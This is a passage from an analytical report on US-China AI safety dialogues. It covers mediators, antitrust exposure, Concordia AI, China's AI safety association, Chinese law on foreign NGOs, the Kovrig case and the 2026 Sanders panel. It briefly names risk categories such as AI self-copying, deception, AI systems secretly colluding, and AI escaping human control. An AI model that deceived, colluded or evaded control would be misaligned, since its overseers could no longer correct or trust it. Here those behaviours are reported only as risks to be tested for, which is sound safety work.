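The drawback is that outsiders have to take much of HD's success on trust. HD counted 55 "valuable results" in 2025, but it says it leaves out some progress when publicity could harm a process. Its board and donors can presumably ask for more information, but the public cannot, even though their taxes pay for much of the work. The Shaikh Group has said far less publicly about its AI talks, and without the Financial Times's sources there might be no public record of them.

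Mediators' lack of technical knowledge can be a problem even when everyone is frank. An unnamed senior official told DefenseScoop that, in an unofficial discussion of acceptable error rates for military AI, a Chinese official suggested a "75% safety level". The Americans were appalled that he would accept a 25 per cent risk of an accident. He then asked, possibly as a joke, whether the loss would be "one dead American".

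A good mediator could calm everyone down after such a remark, but someone also has to ask what the 75 per cent refers to. If a system has a 25 per cent chance of causing an accident each time it is used, the chance of at least one accident in ten uses is about 94 per cent, and no sensible commander would want it. If the system passes 75 per cent of a set of deliberately difficult tests, it might be fairly safe in ordinary use. A mediator who doesn't know the difference may focus on hurt feelings and not notice that the two sides haven't yet disagreed about anything.

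Hiring a technical co-chair would solve much of this problem. But the co-chair would probably come from a university, a government laboratory or an AI company, and might bring interests that the mediator does not have.

### Company secrets and company interests

AI companies' staff are valuable participants, but they have secrets to protect. *Topics for Track IIs*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposes that participants share only safety methods with low "capabilities externalities", meaning they do little to make AI more powerful. Its example is anomaly detection, or noticing when a system starts to behave in a potentially dangerous way.

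This is a sensible rule for limiting danger, but it doesn't protect commercial secrets. In the summer of 2026 the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the American models' answers. Suppose an American engineer explains to Chinese colleagues how her company spots accounts that criminals control. The method wouldn't make anyone's model more capable, but it might help a competitor disguise the accounts it uses for distillation, and her employer would be right to object. She would also have to consider American export controls, which can cover technical information as well as chips.

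Companies also stand to gain or lose from what the participants recommend. A large developer may sincerely want strict safety tests and also know that smaller competitors could not afford them. A mediator can ask companies to declare such interests, but cannot remove them.

Company leaders can now also speak to governments without a mediator. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to a working lunch with G7 leaders, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Private conveners are therefore less useful to these companies for reaching Western officials, but they can still offer contact with Chinese experts, since China is not a member of the G7.

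### The antitrust lawsuit

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition, even if each company could lawfully take the same step alone. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in California, as Huamani reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

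The plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers across the country, allege that the leaders made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The plaintiffs do not object to companies slowing down independently, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

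The plaintiffs may find it hard to show that the four men agreed to carry out a plan rather than just agreeing with an essay. But the suit should worry anyone who wants to bring these companies together in private. The 2023 Geneva meetings included three competitors, and one participant spoke of the need for agreement among them. This does not suggest that anyone broke the law, since companies in many industries lawfully develop safety standards together, but a plaintiff's lawyer could still quote the remark to a jury.

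Secrecy makes the problem worse, because competitors who meet without an agenda or minutes will struggle to prove later that they did not discuss release dates. The Chatham House Rule would not help them much. It is a promise between participants, and a court could still order them to hand over their notes.

What the companies discuss matters a great deal. Customers lose nothing if two companies warn each other about a new way to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack, but a mutual promise to delay their next models by six months is what the plaintiffs complain about. A cautious convener could ask companies to address their proposals to governments instead of making promises to each other, since even these plaintiffs accept that companies may ask for regulation.

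Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for one. A waiver seemed unlikely that September. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an antitrust exemption for such powerful companies, and Trump had rejected the calls for regulation.

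### China's reply to the companies

Amodei wanted China to cooperate in a slowdown. But in the same essay he warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world, and asked the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China (Castillo and Chan, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). A Chinese official could easily conclude that he wanted China to slow down and stay behind.

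The foreign ministry complained about fearmongering on 14 September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented this as a response to the call for a slowdown and did not mention chips, one of the likely reasons for the complaint.

The next day the same spokesman, Guo Jiakun, was milder. Beijing had turned down an American company's plan, but it had not denied the danger the plan was meant to address. Guo said that China took the risks of AI seriously and that countries should promptly strengthen safeguards to stop it "from getting out of control". He also said that no country or company could find effective solutions alone, and that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Chinese authorities had also published a new version of their AI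 safety framework that Monday.

Chinese experts might have considered a slowdown more seriously if a mediator had raised it privately and separately from chips. They could then have asked what their companies would have to give up, and how anyone would check that American companies had slowed down too. But the mediator could not have stopped Amodei from arguing for chip restrictions in public, and Chinese participants would have read the essay before the talks.

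## Concordia AI and the conditions for independent work in China

Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that studies AI safety and brings Chinese and foreign experts together. In October 2026 it sent a delegation to OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco to brief staff on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* that American researchers especially wanted to know whether China would consider slowing down its most advanced AI if the United States did the same.

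Concordia was willing to discuss a slowdown only a month after the Chinese foreign ministry had called an American proposal for one "fearmongering". A foreign nonprofit would need a Chinese partner, usually one with ties to the state, to hold the same conversation in Beijing, and that partner would have to notify the police beforehand.

### Who runs Concordia and who pays for it

Brian Tse, Concordia's founder and chief executive, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before he turned to AI safety. He is an affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to SCAI's *Brian TSE* (2025). Kwan Yee Ng, who oversees Concordia's international work, previously worked at Peking University and helped write an international scientific report on AI safety that Yoshua Bengio led. At Concordia she has worked on track-two dialogues and contacts with the United Nations, according to the Oxford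 Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. These connections make it easy for Concordia to invite Western scientists, but its staff may worry more about extreme risks than most Chinese specialists do.

Concordia calls itself a social enterprise, meaning a business with a social purpose. Chinese national law has no separate legal form for social enterprises, so the label doesn't show whether Concordia is a company or a registered nonprofit. Many Chinese civic groups register as companies because a nonprofit usually needs a government sponsor.

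Concordia AI said in the first issue of its newsletter, *AI Safety in China #1*, that no government or political group funded it or was affiliated with it. This rules out state money but does not identify its funders. Concordia also gives expert advice on AI safety. Readers might ask whether it is lenient towards AI companies if they pay for that advice, and Chinese officials might ask who chose its subjects if American foundations pay. Publishing its income by source would answer both questions.

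### Reports, model tests and a risk framework

Many foreigners know Concordia through its annual report, *State of AI Safety in China*, and its newsletter. Much of the material these publications cover is available only in Chinese, and Concordia's staff can say which documents carry official weight.

Concordia's publications can also be critical. The 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai issued an action plan that proposed joint safety testing and sharing information about threats. In its *Special Edition* on the conference, Concordia wrote that the plan's practical impact was uncertain, because the central government had not issued it directly and no public body had the job of carrying it out. Concordia also found that Chinese companies' descriptions of their safety practices were too generic to reveal much about any one company.

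Concordia also tests AI models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk scores had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold, according to the archive of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

In July 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a framework for companies that build general-purpose AI. It describes how developers should identify severe risks, set thresholds, test models against them and reduce the risks. It sets a red line and early-warning indicators for each kind of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, self-copying, deception, and AI systems that secretly work together. The laboratory then tested 18 leading models for signs that they had crossed any of these red lines.

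Most of these risks are also among the Beijing red lines that Chinese and Western scientists signed in 2024, and the indicators resemble the thresholds they proposed in Venice later that year. Tse and several of the laboratory's researchers signed the scientists' Shanghai statement the month the framework came out. This overlap looks more like a transfer of ideas than anything in the official declarations does. But American AI companies had already published frameworks with a similar structure, so the drafters could have borrowed from those. The framework is only guidance, and no Chinese law requires developers to follow it.

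An idea from the laboratory did reach at least one official. The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, argues that AI's safety should improve as fast as its capabilities, which would form a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, praised this "45-degree law" at the 2025 conference. The principle is hard to apply, though, because safety and capability have no common unit of measurement.

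### The forums in Shanghai

Concordia has hosted a forum at the World AI Conference in each of the last three years. At the first, on 5 July 2024, a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai city government gave the opening remarks. According to Concordia AI, the speakers included Bengio, Zhou, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment.

Cuéllar and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who advises China's cabinet, discussed the official US-China talks held in Geneva less than two months earlier. Both acknowledged that the two governments may have expected different things, which supports Singer's explanation of why the talks produced so little. Concordia put the recordings online.

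Matt Sheehan, also of Carnegie, argued at the forum for "safety in parallel" rather than "safety by agreement". He thought national leaders might struggle to agree on AI safety at first, so experts in the two countries should start by comparing good practice. For example, both countries could test whether their models help people make pathogens, and learn from each other's methods, without signing an agreement. The weakness is that neither country would have promised to continue if testing became expensive.

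Another speaker, Ya-Qin Zhang, suggested devoting 10 per cent of AI research and development to safety. Nine months earlier, he had helped convene the scientists' meeting at Ditchley Park, where participants asked leading developers for at least a third. A law professor at the Shanghai forum supported the higher figure, so it was not taboo there. Zhang may have thought that 10 per cent was more realistic. Whatever his reason, a scientist's signature on a joint statement does not reliably show what he will argue for at home.

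Of the more than 100 forums at the 2025 conference, Concordia counted 16 on AI safety and governance, one more than the year before. It held its own forum again and ran a private workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, co-hosted with Carnegie, two Oxford groups and two Tsinghua centres, one of them the security centre that works with Brookings. The workshop took place 14 months before the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for AI incidents, and it could have helped the idea reach officials. Outsiders cannot check whether it did, because the workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may not reveal who was there.

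President Xi attended the conference for the first time in 2026. Concordia's forum that July covered open-weight models, AI that improves itself and global governance. Bengio, Xue and Zhou took part, along with Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the United Nations envoy for digital technologies. Tse told Sixth Tone that he was hearing more discussion in China about cybersecurity and protecting critical infrastructure.

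### What Concordia can do that a foreign group cannot

Concordia's staff can attend events and hear remarks that are never published. In 2025 they heard Premier Li Qiang open the World AI Conference and reported that his speech, which the government did not publish in full, went further on some topics than the official summary. Concordia can also write a technical framework with a state-backed laboratory and hold meetings without a Chinese partner.

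Some Chinese companies have become more cautious about visitors. In July 2026, Chinese technology firms declined to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). The delegation arrived while the United States was accusing the Chinese company Moonshot AI of improperly using Anthropic's models. The firms might have been more open with Concordia, which has no power to recommend sanctions against them.

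Foreign groups have more freedom than Concordia AI to discuss Chinese politics. Concordia and Carnegie both wrote about a new Chinese AI safety association in 2025. Concordia's *AI Safety in China #19* said that "critical questions" remained about the association's role in China, its relationship with the government and its ability to test AI. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) raised the same questions in Carnegie's *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, but also suggested that the Communist Party backed the association largely because it wanted a place in global discussions, and less because of deep worry about AI. Concordia's article did not discuss the Party's motives.

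This does not prove that Concordia censors itself, since Carnegie's paper was much longer and drew on dozens of interviews. But Concordia's staff live in Beijing and its forums depend on official goodwill, so it has more to lose than a foreign group does. A foreign group whose staff all stay outside China can criticise how the Chinese military uses AI, or campaign in Washington over chip exports, without risking its licence or its staff's freedom. If its staff want to visit China, it has some of the same reasons for tact.

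### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Most of the organisations that foreign conveners meet in China are much closer to the state than Concordia is. Several of the most important belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched during an international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The association describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries.

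The association had eight founding members. Three are academic institutions: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. Three are state-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. The other two are think tanks under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which tests models and helps write standards, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. The China Center has little connection to AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may be there to provide administrative support or represent industry.

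DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* describes the association as a consortium rather than a government office, but notes that all its members are subject to state supervision. Its telephone number and address are at Tsinghua. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while the British institute had started with £50 million a year and over 100 employees. The association mainly represents China abroad and leaves testing AI models to its members, unlike the British and American institutes, which test models themselves. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes obstacles to the association's influence that remained after the 2025 Shanghai conference.

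The association claimed government support from the start, but no official publicly confirmed it until Huo did in July 2025. Huo's agency has coordinated AI policy across the ministries since ChatGPT appeared, as Sheehan explains in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, though it is unclear how well this works. The agency is therefore a plausible patron, and Singer and colleagues had already suggested it, but Huo did not say which part of the government supported the association.

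### Closeness to the state

Chinese leaders often get policy ideas from academics, so an association of well-connected professors can offer excellent access to them. Xi has publicly praised Andrew Yao in a letter, and Xue advises the cabinet. Zheng Nanning, a former university president, briefed the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, on AI in April 2025. Three months later, he warned the Shanghai conference that AI that controls its own training could escape human control. He could have given the Politburo the same warning, but it is unknown whether he did.

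The same connections make it hard for a foreigner to know whose opinion they are hearing. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister who publicly championed the association, used an article about its launch to disagree with Bengio, who had warned that releasing the most powerful open-weight AI models could lead to catastrophe. Fu replied that open models might be easier to misuse, but that openness also helps people find problems. Many Western researchers share this view, but it also suits China, because Chinese companies are among the leading developers of open models. Readers cannot tell from her article alone whether she was giving her own judgement or protecting an industry.

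A convener can learn more by comparing what the association tells different audiences. "Safety" comes before "development" in its English name and after it in the Chinese one. In the English version of the document it presented in Paris, the association calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. In the Chinese version, it calls only for early warning about such systems. A threshold would give a regulator a fixed point at which to act, so the Chinese text commits the association to less. The English wording is close to what Yao, Xue and others had signed in Venice five months earlier, which suggests that the scientists' ideas had reached a body with government support but were weakened in the Chinese version.

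The association's members can also bring in companies. In December 2024, 17 Chinese firms endorsed voluntary safety commitments that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had promoted. By July 2025, 22 firms had signed on, and a new version committed them to "actively participating in global dialogues" on AI safety. A convener could quote this promise in an invitation, though the snub to the congressional advisers a year later suggests that firms will still choose which foreigners they meet.

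American law also makes dialogue harder. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US Entity List, so Americans need a licence to send it controlled goods or technology. They can still talk to its staff, but a cautious university or company might not want to pay lawyers to find out what its researchers may discuss.

In 2025 China proposed a global AI cooperation organisation with a headquarters in Shanghai. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that it would replace the association as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. If that happens, a foreign convener who relied only on the association would have to build a new relationship, though probably with many of the same people.

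### The law on foreign organisations

China's law on overseas nongovernmental organisations took effect on 1 January 2017. It covers foundations, think tanks and other nonprofits from outside mainland China, and puts the police, under the Ministry of Public Security, in charge of them. Its stated purposes are to regulate and guide their activities, protect their lawful rights and promote exchange and cooperation. It forbids them to endanger national security or take part in political activities, but does not define "political". Advice on how China should regulate AI might therefore count as political, depending on how officials interpret the law.

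A foreign organisation that wants a permanent office has to find an official sponsor, known as a professional supervisory unit, from a list of government departments and other approved bodies. With the sponsor's agreement, it registers the office with the police. Each year it then submits a plan of activities and a report with audited accounts. Sponsors have little to gain from taking on a foreign group that works on a sensitive subject, and they share the blame if something goes wrong.

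A foreign group without an office in China can carry out "temporary activities" there for up to a year, but only with a Chinese partner. The partner must be a government body, an official mass organisation, a public institution such as a state university, or a registered social organisation. Companies do not qualify, so if Concordia turned out to be a company, it could help plan a foreign group's workshop but could not be the legal partner.

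Exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities, hospitals, and research institutes in science and engineering come under different rules, so a foreign university can sometimes hold a meeting without the filing that a think tank needs.

### How to hold one workshop in Beijing

Suppose an American think tank with no office in China wants to hold a two-day meeting in Beijing for 20 people to discuss how governments should warn each other about AI incidents. It would have to do roughly the following.

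1. **Find a partner.** A centre at Tsinghua would be an obvious choice, since the university is a public institution and knows the subject.
2. **Agree on the terms in writing.** The agreement and supporting papers cover the workshop's name, purpose, place, dates, budget and source of funds.
3. **Wait for the partner's own approvals.** An international meeting may need permission from the university and from the ministry above it. This can take months, especially if the guest list includes American officials.
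4. **File with the police.** The partner does this at least 15 days before the workshop, and includes proof that the American think tank legally exists.
5. **Send the money to the partner.** The partner keeps the funds for the workshop in its own bank account and records them separately. The think tank may not pay for the activity in China in any other way.
6. **Bring people in.** The partner supplies invitation letters for the visas. The think tank checks whether any American participant needs an export licence for what they plan to present.
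7. **Report afterwards.** The partner sends the police an account of the workshop and its spending within 30 days.

The paperwork is manageable, and many foreign groups complete it every year. The bigger problem is that the convener loses some independence, because the Chinese partner files the papers, holds the money and signs the invitations. The partner can influence the workshop without censoring anything. If it says that the university will not approve a session on military AI, the Americans can drop the session or cancel the meeting, but they cannot find out whether the university really objected.

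Alternatively, the Chinese institution can make the workshop its own event and invite the Americans as guests. This reduces the paperwork and gives the Chinese side even more control, but it may leave doubt about whether the think tank is conducting an activity in China. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams usually avoid the problem by meeting in other countries, though the Chinese participants still need permission to travel.

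### Secrets, espionage and data

Even if a workshop has the required paperwork, what people say there can cause legal trouble. China's law on state secrets covers information whose disclosure could harm national security or interests. Since May 2024 it has also required officials to protect "work secrets", which are not state secrets but could cause harm if leaked. A foreigner may not know that a document falls into either category.

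In July 2023, China extended its counter-espionage law beyond state secrets and intelligence to other documents, data and materials that concern "national security and interests", a phrase the law does not define. If a researcher from a state laboratory told a workshop that an unreleased model gave useful advice on making a nerve agent, foreign safety experts would learn something they need to know, but a prosecutor could argue that the information concerned national security. Organisers can reduce this danger by asking participants to use only published results, but this makes the discussion less useful.

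Under the Data Security Law of 2021, people and organisations need approval from the Chinese authorities before giving data stored in China, including notes and recordings, to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. If an American court ordered the think tank to hand over notes from a session attended by competing AI companies, and the only copy was at Tsinghua, obeying the court without that approval could break Chinese law. Companies that share personal information or "important data" with people abroad may also have to follow separate export rules.

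In China, even a survey may require government approval. In March 2023 the Beijing authorities raided the office of the Mintz Group, an American corporate investigations firm, and detained its five Chinese employees. The city later fined the firm for conducting surveys for foreigners without approval. Chinese officials say that foreign businesses must obey the law, as they would anywhere. The raid also showed that local staff can suffer most when a foreign organisation gets into trouble.

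### The detention of Michael Kovrig

Michael Kovrig had been a Canadian diplomat in Beijing before he joined the International Crisis Group, a nonprofit that studies conflicts and suggests ways to prevent them. For his work there, he interviewed officials and scholars about China's foreign policy, as a convener's staff might do between meetings. On 10 December 2018, officers from the Beijing State Security Bureau detained him.

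Nine days earlier, Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). China detained a second Canadian, the businessman Michael Spavor, on the same day as Kovrig. Many foreign observers saw the detentions as retaliation.

The Chinese government gave other reasons. According to the South China Morning Post, a Beijing newspaper reported that the authorities suspected Kovrig of endangering national security. Foreign ministry spokesman Lu Kang said that the Crisis Group had not registered in China, so its employees would break the law on foreign organisations by working there. Lu added that foreigners had "nothing to worry about" if they respected the law, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Crisis Group says no word from China on detained Canadian employee*.

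Lu was right about the registration. ChinaFile found no Crisis Group office or temporary activity in the police database. But it also pointed out that the law on foreign organisations allows police to detain someone for at most 10 days for working without the right papers, or 15 for more serious offences such as endangering national security. Kovrig was detained for 1,019 days, so that law cannot explain his treatment. Prosecutors charged him with spying in June 2020, and a Beijing court tried him behind closed doors in March 2021 but announced no verdict.

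China released Kovrig and Spavor on 24 September 2021, within hours of Meng reaching a deal with American prosecutors that let her leave Canada. The Chinese foreign ministry said the courts had granted the two men bail on medical grounds, and denied that their cases resembled hers. The timing of both the arrests and the releases makes this account very hard to believe. Chinese prosecutors have never made public any evidence against Kovrig, so it is still unclear whether they had any.

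### What the case changed for researchers

In January 2019, more than 100 scholars and over two dozen former diplomats asked Xi in an open letter to release the two men. They said the detentions would make them more cautious about travelling to China and meeting people there. ChinaFile had also predicted that the case would discourage foreign nonprofits, whatever its outcome. If the authorities used the law on foreign organisations against Kovrig, other organisations would worry about what counted as a temporary activity. If officials cited the law once and then dropped it, as they did, nonprofits might conclude that the law was a political tool and that following it would not keep them safe.

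The number of people who stayed away is hard to measure, because nobody records the trips researchers decide not to make, and because China closed its borders to most foreigners during the pandemic, barely a year after the open letter. Foreign AI experts have since resumed visiting China. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton made what seems to have been his first visit, and met a vice minister and Shanghai's Party secretary.

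But a Nobel laureate invited by the city takes much less risk than an analyst who travels alone to interview people about military AI. The Kovrig case may therefore have changed the kind of contact more than the amount. Large official events still attract foreigners, while private interviews, where a researcher is more likely to hear something unexpected, look more dangerous. Former diplomats have particular reason to hesitate, even though their experience makes them useful in a dialogue.

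A convener can reduce the legal risk by working with a public university, filing on time and keeping to the agenda, but these steps would not help if another government arrested a prominent Chinese citizen the week before the workshop.

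## The Sanders panel of April 2026 and suspicion of foreign influence in the United States

Talking to Chinese experts about AI can cause trouble in Washington as well as in Beijing. On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, held a public panel at the US Capitol on the "existential threat" of AI, and two of the four speakers were Chinese scholars. Critics called the event part of a foreign campaign against American AI. They showed that Chinese state media attack American data centres and that a rich American in Shanghai funds left-wing groups, but they did not show that either was connected to the panel. A nonprofit that invites the same scholars could face the same suspicion and would have less protection than a senator.

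### Who organised the panel and who spoke

Sanders convened and chaired the panel. The notice from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *The Existential Threat of AI and the Need for International Cooperation*, reads "I'm bringing together leading AI scientists", and Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua also names him as the convener in *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). Neither source mentions an outside organiser.

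The American side consisted of Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who founded the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The Chinese guests joined by video at seven in the morning on 30 April, Chinese time, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026), which is why Chinese accounts give the later date. The event lasted about 75 minutes, and anyone could watch it online.

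Both guests have official connections. Xue is dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance and of its Schwarzman College. He also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance and is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and worked with Xue on the expert committee.

Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation* records what the two researchers said. Zeng argued that nobody yet has scientific evidence or a practical way to keep superintelligence safe, and that AI should have no say over nuclear weapons. His institute had sorted threats from AI into 94 classes and found that each mirrored something people already do to one another. He added that he was not against powerful AI.

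Xue called international efforts to manage AI risks fragmented, and blamed slow regulation, geopolitics and uncertainty about the risks. He described China's rules favourably, while admitting weaknesses "here and there". He called the idea of a US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative", and proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work together on safety standards, technology and protocols.

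### The critics' case

Critics attacked the panel before it began. In *Bernie Sanders Partners With China In Anti-AI Crusade*, published in the conservative Daily Wire, Stoll wrote that Sanders was working with people closely linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Stoll cited Tsinghua's work with the Chinese military and its links to hacking, including attacks on Alaskan organisations in 2018. These are reasons to be careful about what Americans share with Tsinghua's laboratories, but Stoll offers no evidence that Xue, who studies public policy, had any part in the hacking.

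Bessent objected too, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reports that Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. Within three weeks Bessent was promising a US-China protocol on AI. He could fairly say that a government negotiating from strength differs from a senator's panel, but he could no longer object to discussing AI with China. Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) noted, however, that Sanders had departed from the view common in both parties that AI is a race between the two countries.

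The Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank that favours building more American data centres, made the fullest version of the case on 18 May in *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). It called the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign" and pointed to Chinese and Russian state media, a network of American nonprofits funded from Shanghai, and donations from European billionaires. It linked all of them to a bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced in March to halt the construction of AI data centres.

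The author, Sam Lyman, had been Bessent's chief speechwriter and earlier worked for a company that builds digital infrastructure. Readers should know this, just as they should know who funds Lyman's opponents, but it doesn't make Lyman wrong. Lyman concedes that investigators still have to determine whether the different streams coordinate.

### State media and fake accounts

Chinese state media do campaign against American data centres. The Bitcoin Policy Institute cites a 2025 video in which the state broadcaster, CGTN, blamed the data centres for rising energy prices, and a March 2026 China Daily article that made a similar argument. The Chinese government pays up to half the energy costs of some data centres in China. American readers have good reason to discount what these outlets say about data centres.

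OpenAI reported in June that there had also been a covert effort, in which users in China generated social media comments and images about data centres and electricity bills (Rosen, 2026). In *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Rosen thinks this makes Sanders's panel look worse, and accuses Sanders of giving Beijing "unwitting assistance". But Rosen acknowledges that OpenAI found no evidence that the posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operation's own accounts. The posts were also about electricity bills, whereas the panel was about losing control of AI.

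Americans have many reasons of their own to dislike data centres. About seven in ten oppose having one built near them, according to a Gallup poll cited in NOTUS's *Republicans Are Investigating Anti-Data-Center Nonprofits Over Their China Ties*. Ryan Fedasiuk, another fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, wants the data centres built but thinks treating public anxiety as a Chinese invention is "the surest path to failure".

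### The Singham network

Neville Roy Singham is an American who made his money in software and lives in Shanghai. He has funded several left-wing American nonprofits, including the New York activist centre The People's Forum, the news site BreakThrough News and the research institute Tricontinental. The New York Times reported in 2023 that groups he funded shared staff and office space and promoted Chinese government positions.

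The House Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, sent letters to The People's Forum in September 2025 and to the other two in February 2026. Its Republican chairman, Jason Smith, suspected them of acting as unregistered foreign agents while tax-exempt. On 21 July the committee subpoenaed all three for financial records and communications with Singham. In October Smith threatened to question BreakThrough's journalists under oath, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2026).

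The published evidence about Singham's money is strong. In its subpoena letters, the House Ways and Means Committee (2026) cites a report that his donor-advised fund, a charitable account from which a donor recommends grants, gave The People's Forum more than $22 million between 2017 and 2022. In 2021, The People's Forum publicly defended taking his money.

The evidence that the Chinese government supplied the money or directed the groups is much weaker. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says the Chinese origin of Singham's payments to a related network in India was "judicially identified", but its source is a Delhi police charge sheet, which is an accusation, not a court finding. The institute also says the committee asked the tax authorities in April 2026 to examine Singham's groups. That letter mainly concerned Chinese-American community associations that had backed political candidates, according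 to the House Ways and Means Committee's *Chairmen Smith, Moolenaar Call on IRS to Examine CCP-Linked Organizations* (2026). By June, prosecutors had not charged any organisation in Singham's network under FARA.

No one has shown that Singham paid for the panel, chose its speakers or knew about it beforehand. The link to the European donations is even weaker. The foundation of the Swiss-born billionaire Hansjörg Wyss gave $1.26 million to a financial reform group, one of more than 230 organisations that signed a letter asking for a halt to data centres. A group with many causes can sign such a letter without its donor asking it to.

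### The invited scholars

The Bitcoin Policy Institute ties the panel to China mainly through Xue and Zeng. Both have often appeared in Chinese state media. Zeng wrote a China Daily article in 2022 that used one of Xi's foreign policy slogans, and Xue told CGTN in February 2025 that American chip restrictions had driven Chinese companies to innovate.

The institute says Xue made the same argument against chip controls on Sanders's panel two months later, but the interval was fourteen months. Neither scholar mentions chip controls or data centres in the remarks that Pekingnology collected. The institute also says the two men came to advise the United States on slowing its AI construction. Zeng did say it was dangerous to continue building AI in the present way, but his warning was to everyone, including China.

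The stronger grounds for suspicion are that Xue advises the Chinese cabinet, and that Americans would have less reason to restrict chip sales to China if they stopped believing in an AI race. Neither scholar criticised Chinese censorship or surveillance, and viewers could not know what they would have said if they lived outside China. Americans had the same difficulty with Soviet scientists at Pugwash. But the audience knew, or could easily find out, who the speakers were, and could judge their arguments. Both men had signed statements with Western scientists warning about advanced AI, so they had not invented these worries for the panel.

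### Have the inquiries reached AI dialogues?

House committees cited the Bitcoin Policy Institute's report in letters in June and September, including one to the Sierra Club and other groups about the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). In *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition*, Portuondo (2026) pointed out that the reports behind the June letter showed funding and similar messages, but no direct coordination between foreign governments and particular American campaigns. Trump said he was "not worried about it" because each country does things to the other.

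*Congressional Investigations*, a tracker kept by the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ICNL), lists no inquiry between August 2025 and October 2026 that targets an organisation for running AI dialogues with China. ICNL is itself concerned about how the inquiries it tracks affect civil liberties.

The closest case is the United States Heartland China Association, which takes mayors and other local leaders to China. On 16 April 2026 the House Select Committee on China (2026) asked it for assurances that it was not an unregistered foreign agent. The committee objected to Heartland's Chinese partners, especially a friendship association that the State Department accuses of trying to co-opt local governments. It also cited Chinese reports that the friendship association had assigned Heartland to find American participants for a meeting in Wuhan in October 2025, a detail that Heartland's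 own account had left out.

The committee asked in its letter for a list of everyone who had taken part in Heartland's programmes with Chinese organisations since 2021, records of Heartland's contacts with American officials and copies of its agreements with Chinese partners. A convener that had promised participants the Chatham House Rule could not answer such a letter without breaking that promise. It could decline, but would find a subpoena much harder to refuse.

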